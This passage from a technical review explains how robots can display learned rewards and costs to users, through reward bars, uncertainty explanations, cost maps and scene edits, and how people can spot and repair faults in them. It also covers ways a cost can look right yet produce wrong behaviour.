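Bars can show how much each feature contributes to a particular choice, which a single weight doesn't. For the coffee robot, route A, the detour, would have a bar of 0.2 for the laptop and one of 1.4 for length, and route B would have bars of 1.2 and 1.0. The user can see that the detour adds 0.4 to the length cost but takes 1.0 off the laptop cost.

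*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bars of this kind on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends. One group saw only the game and the score. Another also saw reward bars, which showed how much future reward of each of six types the program expected from each possible attack. A third saw saliency maps instead of the bars, and a fourth saw both.

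At the end, participants described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanations (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The pooled comparisons include the people who saw both, so they don't show that either explanation is enough by itself.

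The bars also revealed a fault that was almost impossible to see in the program's play. The program predicted large penalties for damaging friends even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. After training, it never seemed to attack a friend by choice, so its behaviour looked sensible. The eight participants who noticed the fault had all seen the bars. That is a small number, but the fault illustrates why someone might want to inspect a learned reward even when the behaviour is good.

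Besides describing the program, participants guessed before each decision which object it would attack. No type of explanation consistently helped them guess correctly. At three of the 14 decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. At one of these points, someone with no explanation could guess correctly by assuming that the program would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

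The amount of material may explain this. Six types of reward and four possible attacks make 24 bars, and each bar could have five saliency maps. But at another decision point, where the program's attention to its own health mattered, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong. Some of the people who also had the maps took this attention into account. More information was harmful in some situations and necessary in others. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand.

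Bars explain one decision at a time, so they show little about how the program behaves in general. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) therefore combined bars with summaries of an agent's behaviour. For a robot arm, a cost map could give a similar overview, and bars could explain why the arm chose a particular route through it.

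### Telling the user what the robot is unsure about

A robot can name the one feature that it probably hasn't learned properly, instead of displaying everything it has learned. Merker and colleagues find such features by measuring how much they vary between demonstrations. When someone concentrates on holding the coffee upright, the cup feature varies little and the laptop feature varies a lot.

The same amount of variation can be large for one feature or scene and small for another, so the program simulates many demonstrators who pay attention to a feature and many who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each group. It then compares the real demonstrations with both groups. Suppose the observed variation is four times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they paid attention to it. If ignoring it and paying attention to it were equally likely beforehand, the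 probability that the person ignored the laptop is 80 per cent.

The program makes this comparison for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that hardly anyone would care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

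The learning algorithm assumes that the person was careless about the named feature in the old demonstrations and careful about it in the new ones, and it assumes the opposite about the other features. In simulation, this usually recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. Height above the table was a partial exception, because simulated people who attended to the other three features often kept the cup at a good height anyway.

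Merker and colleagues also tested their explanations with a real arm, in work presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Each of the twelve participants taught the robot in three ways. The robot either just asked for demonstrations, performed a rollout first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers chose the neglected feature themselves and the robot always named the right one, so the study tested the explanation and not the detection method.

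| | No guidance | Rollout | Verbal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward (as a share of the possible range) | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Mental and physical workload | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the verbal explanation led to a better learned reward, and the three methods differed significantly (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The rollout was no better than no guidance. The differences in workload and preference could easily be due to chance.

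The demonstrations given after a verbal explanation may have been little better than those given after watching the robot, although the result seems to clearly favour words. The learning algorithm used its special assumptions about attention only after a verbal explanation. When Merker and colleagues switched these assumptions off, the change after a verbal explanation was −0.017, about the same as for the other two methods. When they applied the assumptions to all three methods, the verbal explanation still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

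Merker and colleagues argue that the robot is justified in making these assumptions only after it has named a feature, because otherwise it has no information about what the person is concentrating on. This is reasonable, and the participants' reports support it. They overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas after a rollout they often picked the wrong one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that naming a feature helps the robot interpret what the person does next, but much weaker evidence that words help the person give a better demonstration.

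Some participants preferred the rollout. One found it easier to start from the robot's path and make the smallest change that would fix it. A rollout gives people something concrete to correct, though they may correct the wrong thing.

The explanation was also ambiguous. Some participants took uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than under the other methods. Others moved as far away as they could, so the distances varied more between participants after the explanation, with the standard deviation rising from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137. Merker and colleagues suggest showing visualisations of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name. A map of the laptop feature might also help, because it would show how far from the laptop the robot has currently learned to stay.

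### Choosing examples that teach

Rollouts may have done badly in that study partly because people saw only one before they taught the robot. A well-chosen set of movements can reveal much more about the weights than a single movement. The detour shows only that the laptop weight is at least 0.8 times the length weight. Suppose a wall blocks the short detour and the only way around the laptop has a length of 2.5. Going around would add 1.5 to the length and reduce closeness to the laptop by 0.5. If the robot goes straight over the laptop, its laptop weight can be at most 1.5/0.5 = 3 times the length weight. Together, the two movements place the ratio between 0.8 and 3. A third movement in an empty room would not narrow that range.

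Sandy Huang, David Held and colleagues (2017) describe a robot that models how a person infers its objective from what it does, then picks the examples that should teach the person most (*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*). People make these inferences only approximately, so the robot needs a model that allows for this. In a user study with simulated driving, examples chosen with some such models helped people anticipate what the robot would do in new situations.

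Michael Lee's doctoral thesis (2024) is about teaching people reward functions through demonstrations. Narayan recounts that Lee and colleagues found people predicted a robot's actions better when the examples gradually became harder, and when people took short tests and got feedback on their answers. But people still struggled with subtle trade-offs.

Narayan tested whether studying mistakes, which has helped pupils learn mathematics, also helps people learn how a robot behaves. The 39 participants learned about two robots that move on small grids. One had to deliver a package while avoiding mud and sometimes passing through a recharging station. After watching correct demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's path in a new grid. A second group also explained their prediction, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong paths came from mistakes that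 people had often made in an earlier study.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot, either immediately or a day or so later, when 30 participants returned. On average, the groups that wrote explanations or corrected errors improved slightly between the two tests, and the control group got slightly worse. Narayan concludes that this suggests better retention, but the difference in the number of correct paths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59), and the returning groups had only 8 to 12 people each. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

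The written explanations were more informative. Most of the 25 people who wrote them reasoned mainly in terms of costs and trade-offs, such as whether a recharging station was worth the extra distance. They tended to predict the robot's behaviour better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or just restated the goal. So people can infer something like a reward function from behaviour, although they need a series of well-chosen examples and some practice.

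### Comparing one map with another

The 2023 experiment by Sanneman and colleagues is the closest existing test of a spatial cost map. Participants saw a heat map of a 5-by-5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. They ranked features by importance and drew the path from start to goal that would collect the most reward. The rewards in one grid fell steadily with distance from the best square, while those in the other were random.

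The maps did not show all 25 values. They grouped the squares into between one and eight regions, each with a single colour. To choose the groups, a program maximised

information about the reward − β × information about the square

where β says how strongly it should prefer a simple map. Sanneman and colleagues call the second quantity the map's complexity and measure it in bits. A map with one region has a complexity of 0, and a map with eight regions of about equal size has a complexity of about 3. Distortion is the average squared error when someone reads the reward from the map. If two squares with rewards of 1 and 0.5 share a colour that stands for 0.75, each contributes an error of 0.0625.

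The researchers gave some maps a poor grouping, such as vertical strips drawn without regard to the reward, so that they could compare maps that were equally complex but not equally accurate.

Among the 45 people included in the analysis, understanding fell as distortion rose. Distortion had a correlation with the ranking score of −0.97 for the smooth grid and −0.83 for the random one, and with the path score of −0.63 and −0.68. Across both grids together, workload rose with complexity, from a fitted score of about 80 for a map with one region to about 180 at 3 bits. The increase was not significant for the smooth grid alone.

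A second experiment used colours instead of locations. Participants saw a heat map of how much reward each colour was worth, then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Less distorted maps again led to better rankings, but not to significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues think some people found the best path by luck and others had trouble transferring information from the map to the grid. This gives some support to drawing a cost directly over the scene, as the slider study did, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

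The results also suggest using fewer colours. The dots in the slider study could take any shade between dark and light, and three or four bands might be less tiring to read. A band has a visible edge, which would suit the participant who wanted the robot to stay half a countertop away from the stove. But the program would have to put the edge where the robot's behaviour changes, because an edge in the wrong place would be as misleading as the vertical strips.

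## What can a user do after finding a mismatch?

The display that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built let participants judge a learned feature but not change it. A participant who saw that the dark region around a hot stove was too small could give that model a low rating, but could not enlarge the region or point to it. Other researchers have developed methods for repairing a learned cost, mostly without such a display. Each method suits a different fault, and a display can help the user identify the fault.

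| What the user finds | Likely fault | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| The colours are wrong in one region or at one slider setting | Too few answers about that region | More comparisons there |
| The feature looks right, but the robot still goes to the bad places | The feature's weight is too low | A push while the robot is moving |
| No feature covers what the user cares about | A missing feature | Movements that teach the new feature |
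| The robot avoids the place where the laptop used to be | The feature follows a place instead of an object | Moving objects in the scene |
| The user wants a firm limit, such as a minimum height | The cost only discourages low paths | An explicit constraint |

### Wrong values and wrong weights

The obvious way to fix a patch of wrong colour is to answer more contextual feature queries, but random pairs of states rarely include a point inside it. Suppose the patch covers 5 per cent of the hand positions and appears only at the hottest of four settings. Then 1.25 per cent of random states fall inside it, and a user who answers another 100 questions will see it in only two or three. If the user could click on the patch and the program drew one state of each pair from there, every question would be relevant, and 20 would take about two minutes. The other state should sometimes come from a different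 heat setting, so that the colours stay comparable between settings.

A physical correction is quicker, but the usual update changes only the weights. If the user pushes the robot away from a hot stove, the weight of the stove feature rises, so the robot also becomes more cautious around a lukewarm stove, where it may already have behaved correctly. Changing the weights is the right repair when the picture is correct but the robot still passes too close. To repair the picture, a program could turn the push into comparisons between planned and corrected positions, much as Wang and Fitzgerald did. The program would have to assume that the person pushed because of the stove, not the laptop next to it.

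### A feature the robot lacks

Sometimes no weight can explain a push. Suppose the robot has features for the angle of the cup and the height of the hand, but none for the laptop, and the user pushes the arm sideways. Neither feature changes, so the robot has nothing to adjust. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a robot can detect this. It compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on its features:

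confidence = k / (2λ × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is how much people mind the effort. In the example, the smallest push is no push, so with λ = 1 and an actual push whose squared size is 10, the confidence is 7/20 = 0.35. If the robot had a laptop feature, the smallest push that changed it by the same amount might have a squared size of 9.5, and the confidence would be 7. The calculation assumes that people push no harder than they need to, so a clumsy push also lowers the confidence.

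In FERL, low confidence makes the robot ask for feature traces, which are short movements that demonstrate one feature. A user with an inspection display could start the same process after noticing that the list of features does not include the laptop. Teaching the laptop feature takes these steps:

1. The person puts the robot's hand where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop.
2. They move the hand away until they are comfortable with the distance. The program assumes that the feature starts near 1, falls along the way and ends near 0, so high values mark places to avoid.
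3. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights, about ten times in all.
4. The program turns each trace into comparisons, in which every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. It also treats the starting points of all traces as equal to each other, and likewise the end points, which puts the traces on a common scale.
5. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry rule.
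6. The robot adds the feature to its cost with a weight of 0, then uses the original push to update the weight and plans a new path.

A trace of average length has 39 states, which yield 741 comparisons. Ten such traces yield 7,410, plus 90 between starting points and end points. Neighbouring states are nearly identical, so these comparisons contain much less information than 7,500 separate answers would, but the person has to make only ten movements to produce them.

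Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a network that learned a reward from full demonstrations, using three tasks, each with one missing feature. The demonstrations averaged 61 states, longer than the traces, yet the rewards learned with traces were closer to the true ones at every amount of data. They suggest this is partly because good demonstrations avoid bad places, while a trace can start in one.

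In their study, twelve participants with technical backgrounds taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The learned features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than features taught by the researchers (p = 0.096). In a practice round, participants saw a three-dimensional picture of their traces and the resulting feature so they could learn from their mistakes. This comes close to a cycle of inspection and repair, but everyone saw the picture, so the study cannot show whether it helped. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain of success before they saw the final pictures (p = 0.001), which suggests that people have some sense of how well they have taught even without a display.

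Outside a study, users may not know where to start a trace if they dislike a movement without knowing why, or if they want something as abstract as "comfort".

### A feature in the wrong place

A robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one place may keep avoiding that place after someone moves the laptop. When the user pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, the robot's existing features cannot account for the push, so it may infer that a feature is missing. If it then learns a new one, it will have two laptop features, one of them still tied to the old position.

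Lourenço and colleagues therefore check whether an existing feature would explain the push if it had happened at the laptop's old position. In their simulated example, with a laptop and a vase, the program shifted the planned and corrected paths back by the distance the laptop had moved. The laptop feature then totalled 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature was 0 on both. The program attributed the push to the laptop feature and moved that feature to the new position. Someone has to tune the method's confidence threshold in advance. With a display, a user could spot the outdated position without any calculation, because the column of high cost would stand beside the laptop instead of above it.

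The user can also keep the movement fixed and change the scene. In FERRET (Ngui et al., 2026), the robot replays the same movement while the user moves objects until the movement is acceptable. If the user slides the laptop out of the way, the length of the path, the arm's posture and its distance from the table's edge all stay the same, so the edit must be about the laptop. For a model that records where objects are relative to the hand, moving the laptop 30 cm to the right is equivalent to moving the hand 30 cm to the left.

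Ngui and colleagues tested scene edits on their table with the laptop and the harmless cup, where arm movements had misled every model. A model whose inputs included each object's position relative to the hand learned roughly the right feature from the edits. Two models that had to infer these relations from the scene's geometry marked too wide an area, and FERL's network failed to connect the feature with the laptop. An edit therefore helps only if the model can represent what the user changed.

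Ngui and colleagues also taught a context-dependent feature, in which the laptop mattered only when the robot carried an open cup. They moved the arm with an open cup as usual, then added an equal number of "no preference" movements with a closed cup, where every state along the movement should have the same value. These movements serve the same purpose as the "equal" answers about a cold stove. FERL's network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups, while the two geometry-based models had close to zero error for the closed cup.

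The researchers use a headset and a virtual scene, in which a user can swap an empty cup for a full one. The user could also move a stove, which would be impractical in a real kitchen. The researchers made all the movements and edits themselves and have not yet tested whether other people find this natural.

### Editing limits and movements

Feature traces suit preferences that change gradually with distance, and Bobu and colleagues expect sudden limits to be cumbersome to teach this way. *ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lets the user draw such limits in the room. Through a headset, the user sees the learned movement as a row of virtual robot hands above the real table. The program offers three kinds of limit: a plane that the hand must stay above or below, a cone and fan showing how far the hand may tilt, and a cylinder, placed above a target, that the hand must stay inside.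 Any virtual hand that breaks a limit turns bright red.

The user adjusts a limit with pinching gestures, chooses which part of the movement it applies to and sends it to the robot. The program has stored a distribution of the demonstrated positions for each stage of the movement. It samples positions from these distributions, discards those that break the limit, fits a new distribution to the rest and shows the new movement for approval.

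Luebbers and colleagues taught a robot three skills with eight demonstrations each, then changed the situation by turning a crate, adding an obstacle or moving a bowl. In each case, a member of the research team adapted the movement by adding a limit, without new demonstrations. The whole process took 120 seconds on average. An ordinary user might take longer or make mistakes. The method also needs varied demonstrations. If none of them showed the object held at the crate's new angle, discarding the unsuitable positions could leave too few to work with.

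A limit is either met or broken, so it cannot represent that a hotter stove calls for more distance. A limit would suit the participant who asked for a distance of half a countertop, but the cylinder keeps the hand inside it, so this participant would need another kind of limit that keeps the hand out.

In *MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026), a user can change a learned movement by pushing the robot's arm, by speaking or typing, or by dragging points on a screen. The screen shows the original path in blue and the changed one in yellow, and it can show the original and updated models side by side, so the user can check an edit before the robot moves. Instructions such as "avoid the blue box" go to a language model, which can only choose among functions that the developers have already checked. At a trade fair in 2025, Knauer and colleagues observed that visitors used touch for small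 corrections, speech for general instructions and the screen to compare paths before and after a change, but they did not measure how well any of this worked.

MOMO displays a learned movement and how much it may vary, not a cost. If the user drags a point on the path away from a laptop, the robot takes the new path, but the point does not record that the laptop was the reason. Still, a before-and-after view would be just as useful for a cost. Training a neural network on new answers about a hot stove can also change its values for a cold stove. Two clouds of dots on the same colour scale, one from before training and one from after, would show such side effects, as would a single cloud coloured by the difference.

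### Does feedback about learning improve teaching?

These repairs work better if the user knows what the robot has and hasn't learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) concludes from earlier research that showing people this can improve their teaching and increase their trust. The review adds that it is still unclear when a teacher and a robot have reached the same understanding, partly because most studies rely on questionnaires that people fill in afterwards.

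The review includes a new experiment in which twelve people taught a real robot arm to assemble a chair. The arm started with an incomplete model of the task, and participants could stop it and move it to the right position. Each participant worked under three conditions. In one, they watched the arm without any added feedback. In another, a computer screen showed spheres at the positions the robot had learned to reach, green for low uncertainty and red for high. In the third, a headset showed the positions in the real scene, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the participant's wrist when the arm approached an uncertain one. The program measured uncertainty by training several networks from different random starting points and checking how much their outputs differed.

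Participants who only watched the arm were wrong 35 per cent of the time about which chair leg it was working on, so they corrected the wrong part of the task. This never happened with the screen or the headset. The robot also picked up and placed the legs more accurately after teaching with either display, and most accurately with the headset. Participants still liked the screen best, and several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable.

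The study by Habibian and colleagues is good evidence that people give better corrections when they can see where a robot plans to move. It is weaker evidence for cost maps, because this robot had learned positions to move to, not a cost function, and a cost map doesn't directly show where the arm is heading. The paper also describes the group of networks only for the two conditions with displays. If the robot averaged several networks only in those conditions, the averaging may account for some of the improvement over just watching the robot, but it could not explain why the headset did better than the screen, because both would have used it.

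A robot can also reveal what it has learned through its questions. In Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey's *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot knows that it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. A question that compares a low path that stacks them with a high path that doesn't is informative for the robot, but it gives the person the impression that the robot is unsure about stacking as well. The researchers assume that people expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned:

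likelihood of a question ∝ exp(−squared distance between the question and the learned behaviour)

The distance compares the average and the spread of each feature. Suppose the robot has learned a stacking distance of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question showing two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches this exactly. If one of the paths misses the stack by 1, the average and the spread of the stacking distance both become 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.5, and the likelihood is 61 per cent of its value for the matching question. After three such questions it falls to 22 per cent, so the person has reason to doubt that the robot knows how to stack. To choose a question, the robot adds how much it expects to learn from the answer to how strongly the question should convince the person of what the robot has really learned.

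Ten people tested this with a real robot arm. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve purely informative questions, participants were unsure about every part of the task, including the parts the robot had learned. After twelve questions of the combined kind, they recognised that the robot had learned everything except which cup to pick up. In another task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. Participants answered all twelve informative questions, but stopped after about six of the combined kind.

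Feedback can keep people from teaching too much as well as too little. In the slider study, a picture after every ten answers might have let some people stop well before the hundredth.

People may also need practice in giving the robot useful input. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to rate eight robot movements with a slider, and the robot used the ratings to learn to reach a point. Half of the novices then practised with a second bar that showed the correct reward next to their own, and the others practised without it. In a final test without the bar, the guided group's reward errors were 83 per cent smaller than before training, and the errors in the robot's path were 89 per cent smaller. The control group did not improve significantly.

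When the guided group taught a new skill, reaching a line, their reward errors were 64 per cent smaller than before. The robot's path errors fell by 70 per cent, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that the measure was less sensitive for this skill because different behaviours can earn the same total reward.

*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports clearer transfer for demonstrations. After people practised with augmented-reality guidance, the success rate of the robots they taught rose from 14 to 75 per cent on the object used in training and from 22 to 91 per cent on a new one. The control group's rates barely changed.

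For a personal preference, nobody can display the correct reward during practice. Sun and colleagues' formula penalised large movements, so it gave the lowest reward to a large movement that went straight to the target. Participants had to learn this counterintuitive rule. A kitchen robot could use similar exercises, with made-up preferences, to teach people how its slider or traces work, but users would still have to decide for themselves how far the coffee should stay from the laptop.

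## How can a cost be wrong when its picture looks right?

Users can fix only the faults they notice, and some faults don't show in the picture. Sampling, averaging and colour scaling can each hide part of a learned cost. Even a perfectly drawn cloud of dots covers only some contexts and one arrangement of the room, and it doesn't show the weights or the reasons behind the colours.

### Combinations that no slider reaches

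The display that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues built varies one contextual element at a time and keeps the others at zero. Suppose a kitchen has two elements, stove heat and utensil sharpness, with four settings each. If the user can move either slider while the other is at zero, they see 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 16 combinations, because both sliders include the one where everything is zero. With three elements, they see 10 of 64. Participants in the study saw even fewer, because each feature came with a single slider, which covered 4 of the 16.

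The missing combinations mattered to the participant whose rule about hot stoves had an exception for the spatula. The paper doesn't state which utensil had a sharpness of zero, so we can only infer what this person saw. If it was the spoon, the slider showed the general rule but never the exception. If it was the spatula, the slider showed only the exception, and a model that had learned the preference perfectly would have looked the same at every heat, just like a model whose cost didn't depend on heat.

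The robot may well have learned the exception, since its network receives the sharpness along with the rest of the state. The study used eight levels of heat and four of sharpness, which makes 32 combinations, and the 100 questions showed 200 states. If all combinations were equally common, about 50 of those states included a spatula, but only about six included a spatula at any particular heat. The network could have learned something from these examples, but there are too few to assume it learned the exception without checking.

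A program could look for such exceptions itself. For each hand position, it would calculate

interaction = value(hot, knife) − value(hot, spatula) − value(cold, knife) + value(cold, spatula)

and do the same for other pairs of settings. If the result is always zero, the effects of heat and utensil simply add up, and two separate sliders show everything. For this participant, a spot beside the stove should have a value of 0 with a hot stove and a knife, and 1 in the other three cases (higher is better). That gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The display could open with the combinations that have the largest interactions, so the user wouldn't have to go through all 16 pictures.

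### Correct features with the wrong weights

The simulated users have three features with five possible weights each, which gives 125 possible rewards for each scene. All 125 share the same three feature pictures. The human participants taught only features, not weights, so the study couldn't show whether people would notice a wrong trade-off.

Suppose the robot has learned the stove and laptop features correctly and must choose between two positions for a cup of coffee. The first is far from the hot stove but close to the laptop, with a stove value of 0.9 and a laptop value of 0.2. The second has a stove value of 0.3 and a laptop value of 0.9. With both weights at 1, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the robot picks the second position, which has the higher total, and keeps the coffee away from the laptop. If the laptop weight is 0.5 instead, the totals are 1.0 and 0.75, and the coffee goes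 next to the laptop. The choice changes at a laptop weight of about 0.86, but the pictures of the two features stay the same.

Besides drawing the total cost, the display could express the weights as an exchange rate. If a change of 0.1 in either feature corresponds to 8 cm, a robot with a stove weight of 1 and a laptop weight of 0.5 will move up to 16 cm closer to the laptop to get 8 cm further from the stove. Most people would have an opinion about that trade but not about a weight of 0.5. For calibrated features, the rate varies from place to place, so the program would have to calculate it for the spot the user is looking at.

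### The right answer for the wrong reason

A learned reward can also depend on something that was present in the preferred examples but was not the reason they were preferred. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state can make this problem worse.

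In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) test for this error with a simulated robot that has to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube is always red, so "prefer the larger cube" and "prefer the red cube" fit every comparison equally well. A picture of the learned reward in a training scene would show a higher reward for the same cube under either rule. The two rules favour different cubes only when the larger cube is blue.

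The ReCouPLe method adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A network converts each movement into a list of numbers, and a fixed language model converts the reason and the task description into lists of the same length. The program treats the reason as a direction and splits the movement's list into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, which splits the reward in the same way. In training, the part of the reward along the reason must explain the person's choice by itself. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference in the remaining part.

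Suppose the movement to the large red cube scores 0.2 on the part that matches the reason and 1.0 on the rest, while the movement to the small blue cube scores 0.1 and 0. The totals are 1.2 and 0.1, so the Bradley–Terry rule predicts the person's choice with a probability of 0.75, even though nearly all of the difference is unrelated to size. The part that matches the reason, used alone, gives a probability of only 0.52. ReCouPLe therefore pushes the network to widen the gap in that part, and the penalty pushes it to close the gap of 1.0 in the rest.

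The table shows how often the learned rewards ordered pairs of picking movements correctly, so guessing would give 50 per cent. In every row but the first, the robot learned from two tasks, and the larger cube was red in one and blue in the other.

| Training method | Scene as numbers: usual colours | Scene as numbers: swapped colours | Images: usual colours | Images: swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
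| Choices only, one task | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Choices only | 95.3% | 60.0% | 87.0% | 16.7% |
| Choices and reasons, without the split | 94.0% | 62.0% | 84.7% | 29.0% |
| ReCouPLe (strict version) | 99.3% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 70.7% |

A score of 16.7 per cent is far worse than guessing, so the rewards trained on images and choices alone had mostly learned colour. Adding reasons helped only a little, and most of the benefit came from how ReCouPLe uses them. Varied training images also helped. With images from four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, accuracy after the swap rose to 53.3 per cent for choices alone and 96.0 per cent for ReCouPLe.

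People wouldn't have to explain every answer. When the scene was given as numbers and only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, ReCouPLe still scored 78.3 per cent on picking with swapped colours. On a pulling task with numerical input, it scored 86.0 per cent, lower than the 91.3 per cent for the method with reasons but no split. All the experiments were in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons. A real person might give an incomplete reason, or not know why they prefer one movement to another.

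This kind of fault could arise in the kitchen too. In the slider study, the robot received each utensil's sharpness as a number and received no information about its colour. The utensils in the pictures had different colours, so a camera-based reward taught with the same pictures could learn to keep objects of a certain colour away from people.

Demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang and colleagues point out that a path curving around a laptop and towards a person could mean the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or move in curves. If the person says "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks everything except the positions of the hand and the laptop as irrelevant. During training, the program adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any resulting change in the reward.

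### A different layout

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues kept the stove, laptop and person in the same places in every state they generated. The network receives both the distance to the stove and the coordinates of the hand. Because the stove never moves, the network could fit the answers using either one, and nothing in the training data favours the distance. If it relies on the coordinates, part of the dark region will stay where the stove used to be after someone moves it. They did not test this, so it is an inference from how they generated the data, but Ngui and colleagues saw other models make the same mistake with a laptop.

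The display also keeps the objects still, so it can't reveal the fault unless a user moves the stove in the simulated scene and redraws the dots. Training on varied layouts makes the fault less likely. Hwang and colleagues used 20 arrangements of objects in their *Masked IRL* simulations.

A learned reward can become wrong when the physics changes, even if the room looks identical. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a table, and the cup stays put half the time and slides half the time. One reward gives 0 for both outcomes, and another gives +10 if the cup stays and −10 if it slides. Both average 0, so a demonstrator who maximises the average reward would behave the same way under either, and the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which reward is right. On a smoother table, where the cup slides 90 per cent of the time, the first reward still averages 0 but the second averages −8.

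Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If a reward depends on the outcome of an action, even unlimited demonstrations in one environment essentially don't constrain its average in another environment wherever the physics differ. Comparisons can constrain it more, because a person can directly compare a cup that stays with one that slides. The problem disappears when the reward depends only on the current state, as the kitchen features do.

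### From a correct cost to a surprising movement

The robot chooses a movement by its total cost, but the colours show the cost at single points. Suppose a dark band two states wide lies across the direct route, with a cost of 1 per state. A detour adds 30 states at 0.1 each. Crossing the band costs 2 and the detour costs 3, so the robot goes straight through a region that a user might have taken for a barrier. If the program records states at regular time intervals, the robot can also halve the cost of the band by crossing it twice as fast.

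A narrow band may add nothing to the cost of a movement that crosses it. Merker and colleagues store each movement as 21 states. If these are evenly spaced along a one-metre path, they are 5 cm apart, so the hand could cross a band 4 cm wide without any state falling inside it.

Planners also make mistakes. A planner that improves a path through small adjustments may leave the coffee above the laptop if every small adjustment raises the cost at first, even when a larger change would reach a much better route. The user then sees a correct picture and bad behaviour. Jenner and Gleave note that when a trained robot performs badly, it is unclear whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training that was supposed to maximise it.

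A good planner can be a problem for the opposite reason, because it finds small errors in the cost. If 10 of 5,000 dots are wrongly marked as excellent, a user could easily overlook them, but a planner that searches for the best position will head for them. Tien and colleagues observed this pattern when they optimised faulty rewards. The behaviour moved away from the situations in the training data, and it scored highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one.

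### Different costs, same behaviour

A picture can also look wrong when the cost is fine, because very different costs can lead to the same movements. The simplest example is a cost multiplied by a positive number. Among the 125 simulated rewards, 26 pairs differ only by a factor of two. In one pair, for example, every feature has a weight of 0.5 in one reward and 1 in the other. A robot would plan the same movements with either. The scale does matter for predicting people's answers. With costs of 1.6 and 2.2 for the two coffee routes, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that a person will choose the one with the lower cost with a probability of 0.65, but with costs of 16 and 22 the probability is over 0.99.

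Adding a constant to every state's cost can change which route the robot chooses if the routes differ in length. Suppose route A, the detour, has 28 states and route B, over the laptop, has 20. Adding 0.1 per state raises A's cost from 1.6 to 4.4 and B's from 2.2 to 4.2, so the robot now carries the coffee over the laptop. If both routes had 21 states, both costs would rise by 2.1 and the robot would still take the detour.

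Potential shaping, which Jenner and Gleave used to clutter their grid, can change the picture much more drastically. It applies to costs defined on steps between states: each step's cost rises by the potential Φ of the state it leads to and falls by the potential of the state it leaves. In the following example, Φ is −3 above the laptop, 2 beside the wall, and 0 at the start and the goal:

| Step | Original cost | Change | New cost |
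|---|---|---|---|
| Start → above the laptop | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Above the laptop → goal | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| Start → beside the wall | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Beside the wall → goal | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The new costs leave each route's total unchanged, at 4 over the laptop and 2 past the wall, so the robot still goes past the wall. But a picture of these costs shows zero cost for moving the cup over the laptop and a high cost for moving it towards the wall, so a user would reasonably expect the robot to choose the laptop route.

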